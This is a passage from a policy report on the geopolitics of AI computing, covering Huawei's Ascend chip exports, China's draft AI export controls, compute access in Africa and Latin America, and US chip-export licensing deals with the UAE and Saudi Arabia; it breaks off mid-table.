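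Huawei also rents out computing from its own cloud regions, including ones in South Africa, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Brazil, Chile and Mexico. Chinese companies ran 39 of the AI-chip regions the Oxford researchers counted. Only 22 of all the regions counted were in China, so at least 17 Chinese-run regions were abroad. But nearly all the chips in that count were American.

Models are the easiest Chinese AI product to export because a government can download DeepSeek's or Alibaba's open weights and run them on Nvidia chips without buying Chinese hardware. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) attributes the models' spread abroad to low prices and improving capabilities.

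### Malaysia's one-day Ascend project

In May 2025 the US government announced in a press release that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. It soon softened the release to a warning about the risks of advanced Chinese chips but left the guidance itself unchanged, according to Geopolitechs' *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. On May 19 China's commerce ministry condemned the guidance as bullying.

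That same day Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced a national AI system built on Ascend chips and said the country would deploy 3,000 of them by 2026. The Malaysian company Skyvast was behind the project, which would also use DeepSeek's models. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited the project as a sign that a complete Chinese package had arrived. A day later Teo's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei without explanation. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia, and the trade ministry called the project a private venture.

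Both sides of the debate over strict US controls can cite this case, opponents for the announcement and supporters for the withdrawal. It is a poor guide to other countries because Malaysia had more to lose than most. Malaysia hosts large data centers full of Nvidia chips, and Washington was then deciding who could import more. A government with no such business to protect would risk less by buying from Huawei.

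### From offers to a service on sale

Most of what followed was also tentative. In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered older Ascend chips, in quantities of a few thousand, to potential customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had closed no deals. Patrick (2026) reported that Huawei was considering deploying Ascend chips in Latin America, according to its cloud chief. In September, The Straits Times (2026) described Malaysia and Egypt as markets Huawei was exploring.

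Huawei Cloud took the firmest step on November 30, 2026, when it began selling overseas customers time on clusters of its Ascend 950 chips, two months after the launch in China. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that the system can sustain a training run for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes. Renting this computing does not by itself put chips in the customer's country, because Huawei can serve foreign users over a network from China.

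The 950 is a modest chip by the standards of late 2026. Liang says a supernode of 1,024 chips can perform one exaflop in 8-bit arithmetic, or about one petaflop (a million billion operations a second) per chip. That is half the speed of Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, at the same precision. Huawei compensates by linking many chips tightly, which uses more electricity for the same work. Its next chip, the Ascend 960, is due in 2027.

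### How many chips China can spare

Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all would stay in China. That September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor, and estimated that the Chinese supplier CXMT could make enough in 2026 for only 250,000 to 300,000 910C chips.

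Kessler's ceiling of 200,000 chips was probably too low. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounted for about 6% of AI chips in 2025. If 200,000 chips were 6% of the total, worldwide shipments would have been only 3.3 million, and they were almost certainly much larger. Part of the difference may come from Huawei's stock of processors that TSMC made before it learned that Huawei was the real customer. Huawei has since developed its own memory, so the memory forecast may also prove too low.

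If Huawei does make 600,000 chips and exports 5% of them, those 30,000 chips would equal about 24,000 H100s, slightly fewer than a medium-sized European gigafactory must have when it opens. Exporting more would mean turning away customers at home, where demand is strong. Huawei's Eric Xu says Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). American limits on Nvidia's sales to China therefore also weaken Huawei abroad while its production is short, because more Chinese buyers turn to Huawei's chips, leaving fewer to export.

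The same 30,000 chips look more significant if Huawei sells them in small lots. Liang reports that most commercial uses need only 8 to 16 chips and that Chinese chipmakers' best opportunity is inference, where buyers care more about cost. In lots of 16, the chips could supply almost 1,900 ministries, banks and telecom companies, though each would still have to move its models off Nvidia's CUDA and consider the American guidance. The warning that countries will turn to Huawei is plausible for small systems that run trained models, but Huawei has neither the spare chips nor a confirmed foreign customer for large training clusters.

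### Beijing's draft export controls

Countries that buy from China to avoid American export licenses may soon need Chinese licenses. On October 16, 2026, Beijing proposed controls on 23 AI technologies and consulted on them until November 15. The announcement by 商务部 (2026), China's commerce ministry, also immediately requires a company to register before it sells a listed technology to a foreign buyer, licenses its use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership. The company must state the recipient, country, intended use and expected price. This requirement applies until the final list takes effect and includes deals already under way.

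The draft distinguishes between using Chinese AI and obtaining the technology behind it:

| A foreign customer wants to | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| use a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface | no control |
| download a model that is already public | no control |
| buy finished AI chips | no control |
| have a restricted model installed on local servers | license |
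| buy a complete computing center with 10,000 or more AI chips | license |
| use a center that a Chinese company builds and runs abroad | automatic license for the Chinese company |
| obtain a model trained on China's "core data" | prohibited |

Rong (2026) gives the threshold for clusters in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* and adds that the source code of cluster-management software would also need a license. Malaysia's 3,000 chips would have fallen well below the threshold. A model is restricted if it took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max exceed the parameter limit, but their open versions are exempt because they are public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds the limit, but it is closed, so the exemption does not cover it.

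For a host government, the most important provision in the draft may be the automatic license for centers that Chinese companies own and run. Xinhua reports that installing a restricted model on a Chinese company's own cloud abroad could also qualify for easier treatment. The draft therefore favors the arrangement that gives the host the least control, since a state that lets Huawei run everything would hardly wait, while one that wants to own a large cluster and hold the software's source code would face a full review.

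Beijing also promises easier terms to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body it proposed in 2025, so joining could become one of the conditions for buying a large system. The commerce ministry says most AI technology will stay freely exportable. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who expect little effect on international exchange. Early registrations support their view. According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered to release models openly and license them abroad.

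AsiaOne cites a July Reuters report that Chinese officials had discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. A ministry could keep using any model it had already downloaded, but in the longer term it cannot count on getting newer ones.

### Africa: few chips and few paying customers

Africa has almost a fifth of the world's people and, by industry estimates, less than 1% of its data-center capacity. In the Oxford count, which omits local providers, South Africa is the only African country with AI-chip regions. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) reported in 2024 that only 5% of Africa's AI practitioners had the computing power they needed. That figure comes from users of Zindi, a platform for data-science competitions, so it is a better guide to students and independent programmers than to companies or universities.

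Price explains much of the gap. To adapt a speech model at the global rate, the start-up in the Indian example would have paid $69,000, about thirty times Kenya's annual output per person. African developers pay that rate in dollars, usually without a subsidy like India's.

The most concrete African project belongs to Cassava Technologies, which was founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa and already owns data centers and fiber networks. In 2025 it announced a plan to install 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa, then expand to Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, reaching a total of about 12,000 chips within three to four years. Only the South African site was close to operating that year. Cassava's advantage is that it can add chips to its existing buildings as customers appear. The five countries have more than 450 million people, yet the full 12,000 chips would be only about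 twice the number in Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer.

In May 2024, Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion package for Kenya. G42 is an Abu Dhabi company that removed Huawei equipment to keep its access to American technology. The main project was a geothermal-powered data center at Olkaria, starting at 100 megawatts and possibly growing to a gigawatt. Kenya's peak electricity demand is around 2.4 gigawatts, so the first phase would add about 4%. The grid could probably manage that with new wells, but the full campus would use as much power as all the country's geothermal plants produce. It would also need customers far beyond Kenya, because local companies and ministries could not use all its capacity. The announcement shows Microsoft's interest but is weak evidence of how many chips Kenyans will be able to use.

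Donors and regional bodies offer smaller amounts of computing, or larger amounts of money that they have yet to raise. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments endorsed a $60 billion AI fund, which they hope to raise from public, private and charitable sources. The UAE promised $1 billion for AI projects in Africa that November. Italy and the UNDP opened an AI hub in Rome that aims to connect African start-ups with computing, and the Rockefeller Foundation agreed to help nonprofit groups use Cassava's chips. Rockefeller's offer is the most modest of these, but it directly addresses the shortage of customers by paying for particular users' computing time.

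When several undersea cables off Côte d'Ivoire broke in March 2024, users across West Africa lost access to foreign cloud services for hours or days. Domestic inference capacity would have kept some services running if the model, the data and the login system had all been in the country.

### Latin America: plans, power and a regional model

In July 2024, Brazil set out an AI plan to spend R$23 billion (about $4 billion) by 2028 and to own one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers. More than half of the money was for innovation in companies. Brazilian researchers can already use Santos Dumont, a supercomputer near Rio de Janeiro. An upgrade financed by the oil company Petrobras roughly quadrupled its performance to about 19 petaflops, which some 300 H100s could match at the same 64-bit precision. The machine is useful for university research but far less powerful than the world's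 top five.

The Brazilian government issued Redata, a temporary tax measure to attract private data centers, in September 2025. It suspended federal taxes on equipment for companies that used clean power, spent the equivalent of 2% of their investment on research in Brazil, and made 10% of their capacity available to the domestic market. On a 200-megawatt campus, that 10% could power about 6,400 GB300 chips, more chips than Isambard-AI has. India's tax holiday has no comparable conditions. Such temporary measures expire unless Congress makes them permanent, and Redata lapsed in February 2026 before the Senate had voted on a replacement.

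The largest Brazilian project has a Chinese-founded tenant, TikTok. The company said in December 2025 that it would invest more than R$200 billion (about $37 billion) in a wind-powered data center in the northeastern state of Ceará and planned to open it in 2027. The region often has more wind power than its transmission lines can carry, so a large customer nearby makes sense. TikTok would use the site mainly for its own services.

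Argentina's project with OpenAI is much less certain. The letter of intent with the local company Sur Energy mentioned a project of up to $25 billion in Patagonia, where land is cheap and the wind is strong. A special investment regime offers tax breaks and legal guarantees for 30 years. Argentina's repeated defaults will still make lenders wary, so the project needs OpenAI to commit firmly as the anchor tenant. That is hard to count on given OpenAI's record in Norway and Britain, both richer countries with better credit.

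Chile has stable institutions, plenty of solar power and cloud regions from several foreign companies, but water is scarce around Santiago. After an environmental court partly reversed Google's permit for a second data center there in 2024, the company dropped its original design and said it would start again with air cooling.

Latam-GPT, the region's best-known model, did not require a sovereign data center. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence led the project and released the model in February 2026 with partners across the region. The team adapted Meta's open-weight Llama model with Latin American texts, trained the first version on Amazon's cloud, and spent only about $550,000. The region contributed data and languages, but the underlying model and machines were American. The team planned to train later versions on a new supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá in northern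 Chile.

### Renting, buying Chinese or sharing

A government with a small budget has three realistic ways to get AI computing, and each leaves it with a different kind of control:

| | Rent from a US cloud | Buy a Chinese system | Share a regional machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | often abroad | own territory | one member's territory |
| Owner | US company | the state | the members |
| Daily operation | US company | own staff or Huawei | joint center |
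| Foreign legal risk | US data orders and sanctions | US penalties, Chinese export rules | host's courts, US chip license |
| Spare parts and updates | United States | China | usually United States |

A ministry that rents computing power gets the newest chips and can leave when its contract ends. If it uses open-weight models and keeps a copy of its data, it can move to another cloud within weeks. But it has little protection if the US government orders the cloud provider to stop serving it.

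A purchased Chinese system protects the buyer against that order and keeps working if relations with Beijing deteriorate, at least until parts fail. But the buyer controls the system only if local engineers can run it without Huawei's help. In 2018 Le Monde reported that computers at the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters in Addis Ababa had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China and the African Union denied it. A buyer can reduce the risk of such transfers by monitoring outgoing traffic and holding the administrator passwords itself.

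A shared machine gives its members a vote and spreads the cost. Isambard-AI cost about $55,000 per chip, including the building and other equipment. At that price, ten countries could share 1,000 chips for $5.5 million each. Renting 100 chips around the clock at $2.50 to $3 per chip per hour would cost each country the same amount in just over two years, so sharing would be cheaper over a longer period, excluding electricity and staff. If the members used only 40% of the hours, as in India's pool, renting only those hours would be cheaper for five to six years, which is longer than the chips stay near the frontier. The host could also favor its own users in a crisis, so the treaty would need to fix each member's share and let the other members audit the job records.

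## How the United States trades access to AI chips

Where US law requires a license to export AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can approve an application, refuse it or leave it undecided. Congress created this power to protect national security and support foreign policy. The power also lets the White House ask for something in return for approval, and since May 2025 the Trump administration has done so mostly country by country.

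### From licenses to country caps and back

In October 2023 BIS extended its license requirement for advanced chip exports, which already covered China, to dozens of other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar. Officials worried that Gulf data centers might pass chips or computing time on to Chinese companies. The requirement also covers companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever they are, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains.

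In January 2025, during its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. It required a license for advanced chips almost everywhere and sorted countries into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Limit on imports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the United States and 18 allies, such as Britain, Japan and Germany | no cap |
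| 2 | most of the world, including India, Poland and the Gulf states | about 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, or 100,000 with a government agreement |
| 3 | China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes | almost none |

A buyer in the second tier could import about 1,700 H100s a year without a license, and these chips didn't count toward its country's cap. Companies that met strict security standards could apply for larger quotas of their own. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

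Two days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS sent a new rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* attributes the end of a tiered licensing plan that month to objections from the American AI industry. On July 10, BIS gave approved entities in the UAE access to advanced chips without a license. Four days later, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the diffusion rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades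 UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

Since the US government stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, most countries, including India, Malaysia and Brazil, no longer need a license for chips that go to a company without Chinese owners. The US therefore has much less to trade with them than with the Gulf. It can still threaten to resume enforcement because, as the law firm Miller & Chevalier points out, BIS has never formally removed the rule from the regulations. Commerce told GAO, Congress's audit office, that its 2025 announcement had only started the repeal process.

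A separate rule makes chip factories check who is really ordering from them, because Huawei had hidden from TSMC that it was the real customer. The rule has no license requirement of its own and relied on the worldwide license requirement, so Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that it had lost its force. Kessler had testified that supplying a Chinese front company would violate US controls anyway, but that is a weaker safeguard because investigators have to catch the front company first.

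### How one order becomes a negotiation

On November 19, 2025, Saudi Arabia's Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Hours later the Commerce Department authorized exports of up to 35,000 of them, as Hancock reports.

An order like this starts with an ordinary purchase agreement between the buyer and Nvidia, a server maker or a cloud company. The exporter then applies to BIS, stating how many chips it wants to ship, where they will go and who will use them. BIS passes the application to the State, Defense and Energy departments, which normally have 30 days to respond. If the agencies disagree, the dispute goes up through a series of committees and can reach the president.

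The whole process should take no more than 90 days, not counting the time Washington spends seeking assurances from the buyer's government about how the chips will be used. That is the best time for Washington to ask for something in return, because American officials lose little by waiting, while the buyer may already be paying for land, power and empty data halls.

The White House and the Commerce Department negotiate access to AI chips with the other country's government, often around a state visit, in talks that cover investment, security and foreign policy. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, for example, was in Washington when Commerce approved Humain's chips. Officials can't sell export licenses because the export-control law forbids fees for license applications and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

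The license limits the quantity of chips and adds security requirements. Humain's approval covered less than 6% of the chips it said it wanted, so the Saudi government still had a reason to keep its promises, and American officials could ask for further commitments before approving the next batch. They have less leverage over chips already delivered, though the buyer will still want repairs and the next generation of chips.

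### What the two sides exchange

Investment in the United States is the easiest concession to announce. In its May 2025 agreement, the UAE promised to build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own. It is hard to tell how much new money such promises bring, because Gulf funds such as MGX were already investing in American AI.

American officials also want buyers to limit their ties to Chinese suppliers. This bargaining began before President Trump returned to office; G42 gave up its Huawei equipment under the Biden administration. Inspectors can check this concession fairly easily by looking for Huawei servers, and it is costly to reverse.

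Access to chips can be part of a relationship that also includes military and diplomatic support. BIS justified its easier treatment of the UAE partly by citing the country's status as a U.S. Major Defense Partner. During the Saudi visit in November 2025, Trump also agreed to sell the kingdom F-35 fighter jets and named it a major non-NATO ally. Because the talks covered several issues at once, nobody outside them can say what either government gave for the chips alone.

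### The American AI Exports Program

The US government also wants buyers to take American AI technology as a complete package. In July 2025 Trump signed an order creating the American AI Exports Program, through which the government asks groups of companies to offer chips, cloud services, models, security and applications together for a named country or region. The Commerce Department and other departments choose which packages to support, and federal agencies can help with loans, guarantees and diplomacy.

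Export controls still apply to a chosen package, so its chips need a license wherever the rules require one. The largest deals so far, with G42 and Humain, are poor evidence for the program because they rest on separate agreements between governments that began before the order.

At an AI summit in India in February 2026, the White House presented American AI exports as a route to "real AI sovereignty" (*U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). A complete American package can give a country computing capacity quickly and may suit one with few engineers. But it leaves the supply, and usually the operation and the models, under American control. A country that wants more control would do better to buy the chips and choose its own cloud operator and open-weight models.

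### Pax Silica: many members, few results

Pax Silica is a State Department initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centers. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025. Qatar and the UAE joined early in 2026, followed by India. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature in June. By August the declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on access to AI, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

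The declaration is non-binding, Singapore's digital ministry said when it signed (MDDI, 2025). Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, told IANS in June that he wanted "tangible projects". Prokerala, which carried the interview, lists a cargo-checking system in Panama, a manufacturing course developed with Stanford University and an economic zone in the Philippines, none of which supplies AI chips to a member.

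The funding is also uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, less than Britain spent on Isambard-AI. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that money Congress had approved or the department had spent. It also found no confirmed winner of the Panama contract, worth up to $50 million, although applications closed in August. On November 15 the seven founders, Qatar, the UAE and India signed a second declaration, which proposes five working groups.

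Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, acknowledges complaints that the group is unfocused, centered on the United States and missing Canada and Mexico, but still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind. The idea most relevant to chip deals is the UAE's proposed platform for verifying where American chips are and who controls them, reported in Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. Members could use such a platform to earn larger shipments, but for now signing the declaration mostly signals which side a country is on.

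### Published caps or separate deals

Published caps are easier to plan around. A developer in Poland or India could have looked up the national limit through 2027 and designed a site to fit it. After BIS abandoned the caps, a Semiconductor Industry Association official complained of "a fair amount of regulatory uncertainty". Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025) adds that some companies had heard they could still use exemptions from the diffusion rule, which BIS planned to repeal. But BIS dropped the rule before most companies had to comply, so nobody knows how stable its caps would have been.

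Separate deals give the United States more leverage than a published cap, under which a country gets its quota whether or not it offers anything in return. In a separate deal, a negotiator can ask a rich monarchy for investment, demand stricter security at a risky site, and hold back the next batch of chips if the buyer breaks its commitments. The diffusion rule left some room for bargaining, since a government that signed an agreement could double its cap.

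Deals also give the buyer leverage, especially when American officials want a large investment to announce. Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Call for Keeping Certain Parts of AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports a warning from a group of senators that companies were eager to move AI infrastructure abroad in return for "generous subsidies and preferential treatment." Without a cap on the total, a series of deals that each look reasonable can together move a lot of computing overseas. Humain's 35,000 chips, each more than twice as fast as an H100, already exceeded the standard cap for all of Saudi Arabia.

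Neither approach has a good record on speed. Humain and G42 waited about six months after Trump's Gulf tour for their November 2025 approvals. In another letter, which the Senate Banking Committee published in July 2026, Warren cited reports that BIS had stopped issuing licenses on time. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler 2026) asked Congress for 370 more positions in enforcement but only 38 in the unit that handles licensing. Under the caps, small buyers in the Gulf would have avoided this wait because they could have imported 1,700 H100s a year without a license. For buyers in Brazil or India, the present rules are faster than the caps would have been.

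Private deals carry a greater risk of corruption than general rules do. In May 2025, the month of the UAE agreement, World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to the Trump family, said that MGX would use World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the exchange Binance. In September, The New York Times reported that there was no evidence of an explicit trade between this investment and the chips, and the White House denied any connection. But without a published standard for approval, outsiders can't check whether another buyer with the same security plan would have received the same answer. Companies also lobby over general rules, but a concession in a general rule applies to every company the rule covers, and competitors can read it.

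Allies resented the caps. The diffusion rule put 17 of the EU's 27 members in the second tier, including Poland, which hosts American troops. European allies now need no license, so they have less reason to complain about chips. But US deals with other countries can still offend governments that made sacrifices for American technology. A government that gave up Huawei equipment to get American chips, for example, may reasonably wonder what it gained over China. In January 2026 BIS dropped its presumption against licensing H200 sales to China and began judging applications case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). By July it had approved about $10 billion in licenses, though very few chips had shipped, according to the legislative news service Legis1.

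The caps were too blunt, but there are strong reasons to publish the standards. BIS could publish the security requirements and a limit on total exports while negotiating separately over the largest campuses. The UAE rule partly follows this approach by naming the approved recipients, and Morgan Lewis expects it to become the template for other partners.

### Three bills in the defense negotiations

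Congress may write some general rules of its own. In July 2026, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, lawmakers moved to add three export-control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. They were still negotiating in mid-November and expected to release the final text in December. The three bills would affect foreign deals very differently:

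| Bill | Main provision | Effect on foreign deals |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | extends the ban on selling the most advanced chips to countries such as China for 18 months | little direct effect, but could leave more chips for other buyers |
| Chip Security Act | requires a way to detect whether exported chips have gone to a forbidden destination | new duties at foreign sites, including those in allied countries |
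| MATCH Act | presses allies to match US limits on chipmaking equipment for China | no change to chip licenses, but another American demand on countries such as the Netherlands |

Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Before licensing chips for China, including less advanced ones, the Commerce Department would have to certify that the sale would not reduce American supply or take up factory capacity, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Gulf or Indian buyers waiting for chips from the same factories could benefit.

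The Chip Security Act matters most to host states. The version that a House committee passed in March gives Commerce a year to require, as far as practicable, a security mechanism on exported chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) notes that Commerce could choose software that checks a chip's location or settle for periodic audits. She objects to audits because an operator who knows when auditors are coming can move the evidence first. Chipmakers opposed the bill, but Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster, a supporter, that tracking was feasible, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarized by Newsroom America.

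Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, pushed for the bills in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that no further restrictions on Nvidia's exports to China were necessary (Broadband Breakfast, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) argued that chip controls in the defense bill would harm the American industry. If negotiators leave the bills out of the defense bill and Congress does not pass them separately before its term ends on January 3, 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

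## The Gulf deals: the Abu Dhabi campus and Saudi Arabia's Humain

The United States' largest bilateral chip deals are with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. The UAE's main AI company, G42, gave up its Chinese suppliers and can now import advanced American chips without a license until April 2027. Saudi Arabia's Humain still needs a license. Both countries have announced far more capacity than anyone has confirmed is running.

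### G42's break with China

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). In its early years, G42 bought equipment from Huawei and held shares in Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. American officials feared that G42 could pass US technology to China.

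In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. By February 2024 it had sold its Chinese holdings. Bloomberg later reported that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Tahnoon also chairs, had taken over G42's China-focused fund. The sale therefore did more to cut G42's ties to China than those of Abu Dhabi's ruling family.

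Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* describes the removal of Huawei equipment as a condition of the investment. In November 2025, Microsoft said it had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE and licenses for another 60,400. Together these equal about 26,000 H100s, roughly what a medium-sized European gigafactory must have when it opens.

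Reuters describes the UAE's promise to cut AI ties with China as one of its concessions for American chips in 2025. But the International Institute for Strategic Studies dates that break to 2023, according to the German broadcaster DW. If the institute is right, the UAE had already done part of what it offered in 2025.

### The campus and Stargate UAE

President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025. G42 would build it and American companies would help run it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The announcement reserved the computing for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, which could use the site to serve the nearly half of the world's population living within 3,200 kilometers of it. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement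 would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies.

OpenAI's Stargate UAE project is the campus's first gigawatt. The main companies have these roles:

| Role | Company |
|---|---|
| Builder | G42 |
| Owner of the chips | probably G42 |
| Operators | OpenAI and Oracle |
| Planned first tenant | OpenAI |
| Chip supplier | Nvidia |
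| Networking and security | Cisco |

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* identifies G42 as the likely owner of the chips. If that is correct, the UAE will own more of this project than most host countries own of theirs, and G42 will lose money if the chips sit idle. American companies will still decide which jobs run on them.

Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models. That is plausible for a gigawatt, but his claim is about the cluster's size and doesn't show that any capacity is reserved for Emiratis. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reports that Xiao, by contrast, presented AI services as a possible export business, which would make most of the users foreign.

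At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). That is about what Barakah, the country's only nuclear plant, supplies. On the same basis, Stargate UAE would need 5% of current demand, and its first 200-megawatt phase would need 1%. The first phase should therefore be easy to supply. For the later phases, the Commerce Department's announcement lists nuclear, solar and gas power. Abu Dhabi is also building a solar and battery project that is supposed to deliver a gigawatt around the clock from 2027, enough for Stargate UAE but not for the campus's other four gigawatts.

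### What is running, and the missing lease

OpenAI, G42 and their partners promised the first 200 megawatts for 2026. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first phase was still expected to open before the end of the year, and in late October EconoTimes gave the same deadline for the 200 megawatts. By early December, nobody had reported that the site was running.

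Epoch AI's page, updated on November 18, lists the Abu Dhabi campus's current capacity as zero and projects 200 megawatts for December. The projection is less certain than it looks because the newest satellite image Epoch AI used is a year old and shows only two partly built halls, with no clear sign of others. Epoch AI based its estimate on the pace of construction and on a similar data center in the emirate of Ajman, which has itself been delayed by over a year.

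If the first phase opens on schedule and G42 fills it with chips, it will have the computing power of about 253,000 H100s, ten times that of Europe's JUPITER. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt in January 2028 and puts the cost at $37.9 billion, while Reuters puts it at $30 billion. Since the Iranian strikes on Gulf data centers in March 2026, officials have been revising plans for the rest of the campus and will probably spread it across the country. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

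OpenAI's commitment is also uncertain. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had not signed a lease and that the deal appeared stalled. The plan had been for OpenAI eventually to take all of Stargate UAE, the one gigawatt that makes up 20% of the campus. OpenAI told Reuters that month that it was making "good progress" on infrastructure. No signed lease had been reported by early December.

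Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* that the agreements OpenAI signed in Abu Dhabi in November include a five-year plan to sell its models to Emirati agencies, businesses and schools. In one pilot, OpenAI's models help officials check food-import applications against the rules, and the officials make the final decisions. The models already run on GPUs inside the UAE, so OpenAI can serve Emirati customers without the new campus.

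This gives OpenAI less reason to hurry. G42 needs a tenant more urgently because it has to pay for the halls whether or not anyone rents them. In Norway, Microsoft replaced OpenAI as the tenant of a similar project. G42 could look for a replacement too, but few companies can rent hundreds of megawatts, and the strikes have given all of them a reason to hesitate.

### The November 2025 authorizations

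The Commerce Department's November 2025 approval of chips for Humain also covered G42. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* gives the quantity as "the equivalent of up to 35,000" of Nvidia's GB300 chips. It is unclear from the statement whether the companies had to share that amount, but Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) specifies that each received the full allowance.

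The word "equivalent" means the limit applies to computing power, so a company could buy more chips if they were weaker. This matters for G42, which works with several chipmakers. Its announcement, published by AAP as *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, mentions AMD, Qualcomm and Cerebras. Both approvals came with security and reporting requirements.

Based on the earlier power figures for the GB300, G42's allowance of 35,000 chips would need about 80 megawatts for the computing equipment alone, or two fifths of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts. The allowance was well below the 100,000 chips a year that the preliminary agreement had reportedly given the company. G42 needed another license or a rule change to fill the rest of the 200 megawatts, and it got the rule change in July 2026.

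### The July 2026 rule

BIS sorts countries into groups that determine which exemptions exporters can use. The UAE had been in D:3, for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and D:4, for countries that raise concerns about missiles. On July 10, 2026, BIS removed it from both and added it to A:5, a group that includes close American allies (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register).

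Because BIS now enforces its chip-license requirement mainly for certain D groups, the move alone would have let most buyers in the UAE import chips without a license. BIS prevented that by keeping the requirement for the UAE and exempting a list of approved entities:

| Approved entities | AI chips without a license | Easier access to other sensitive goods | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
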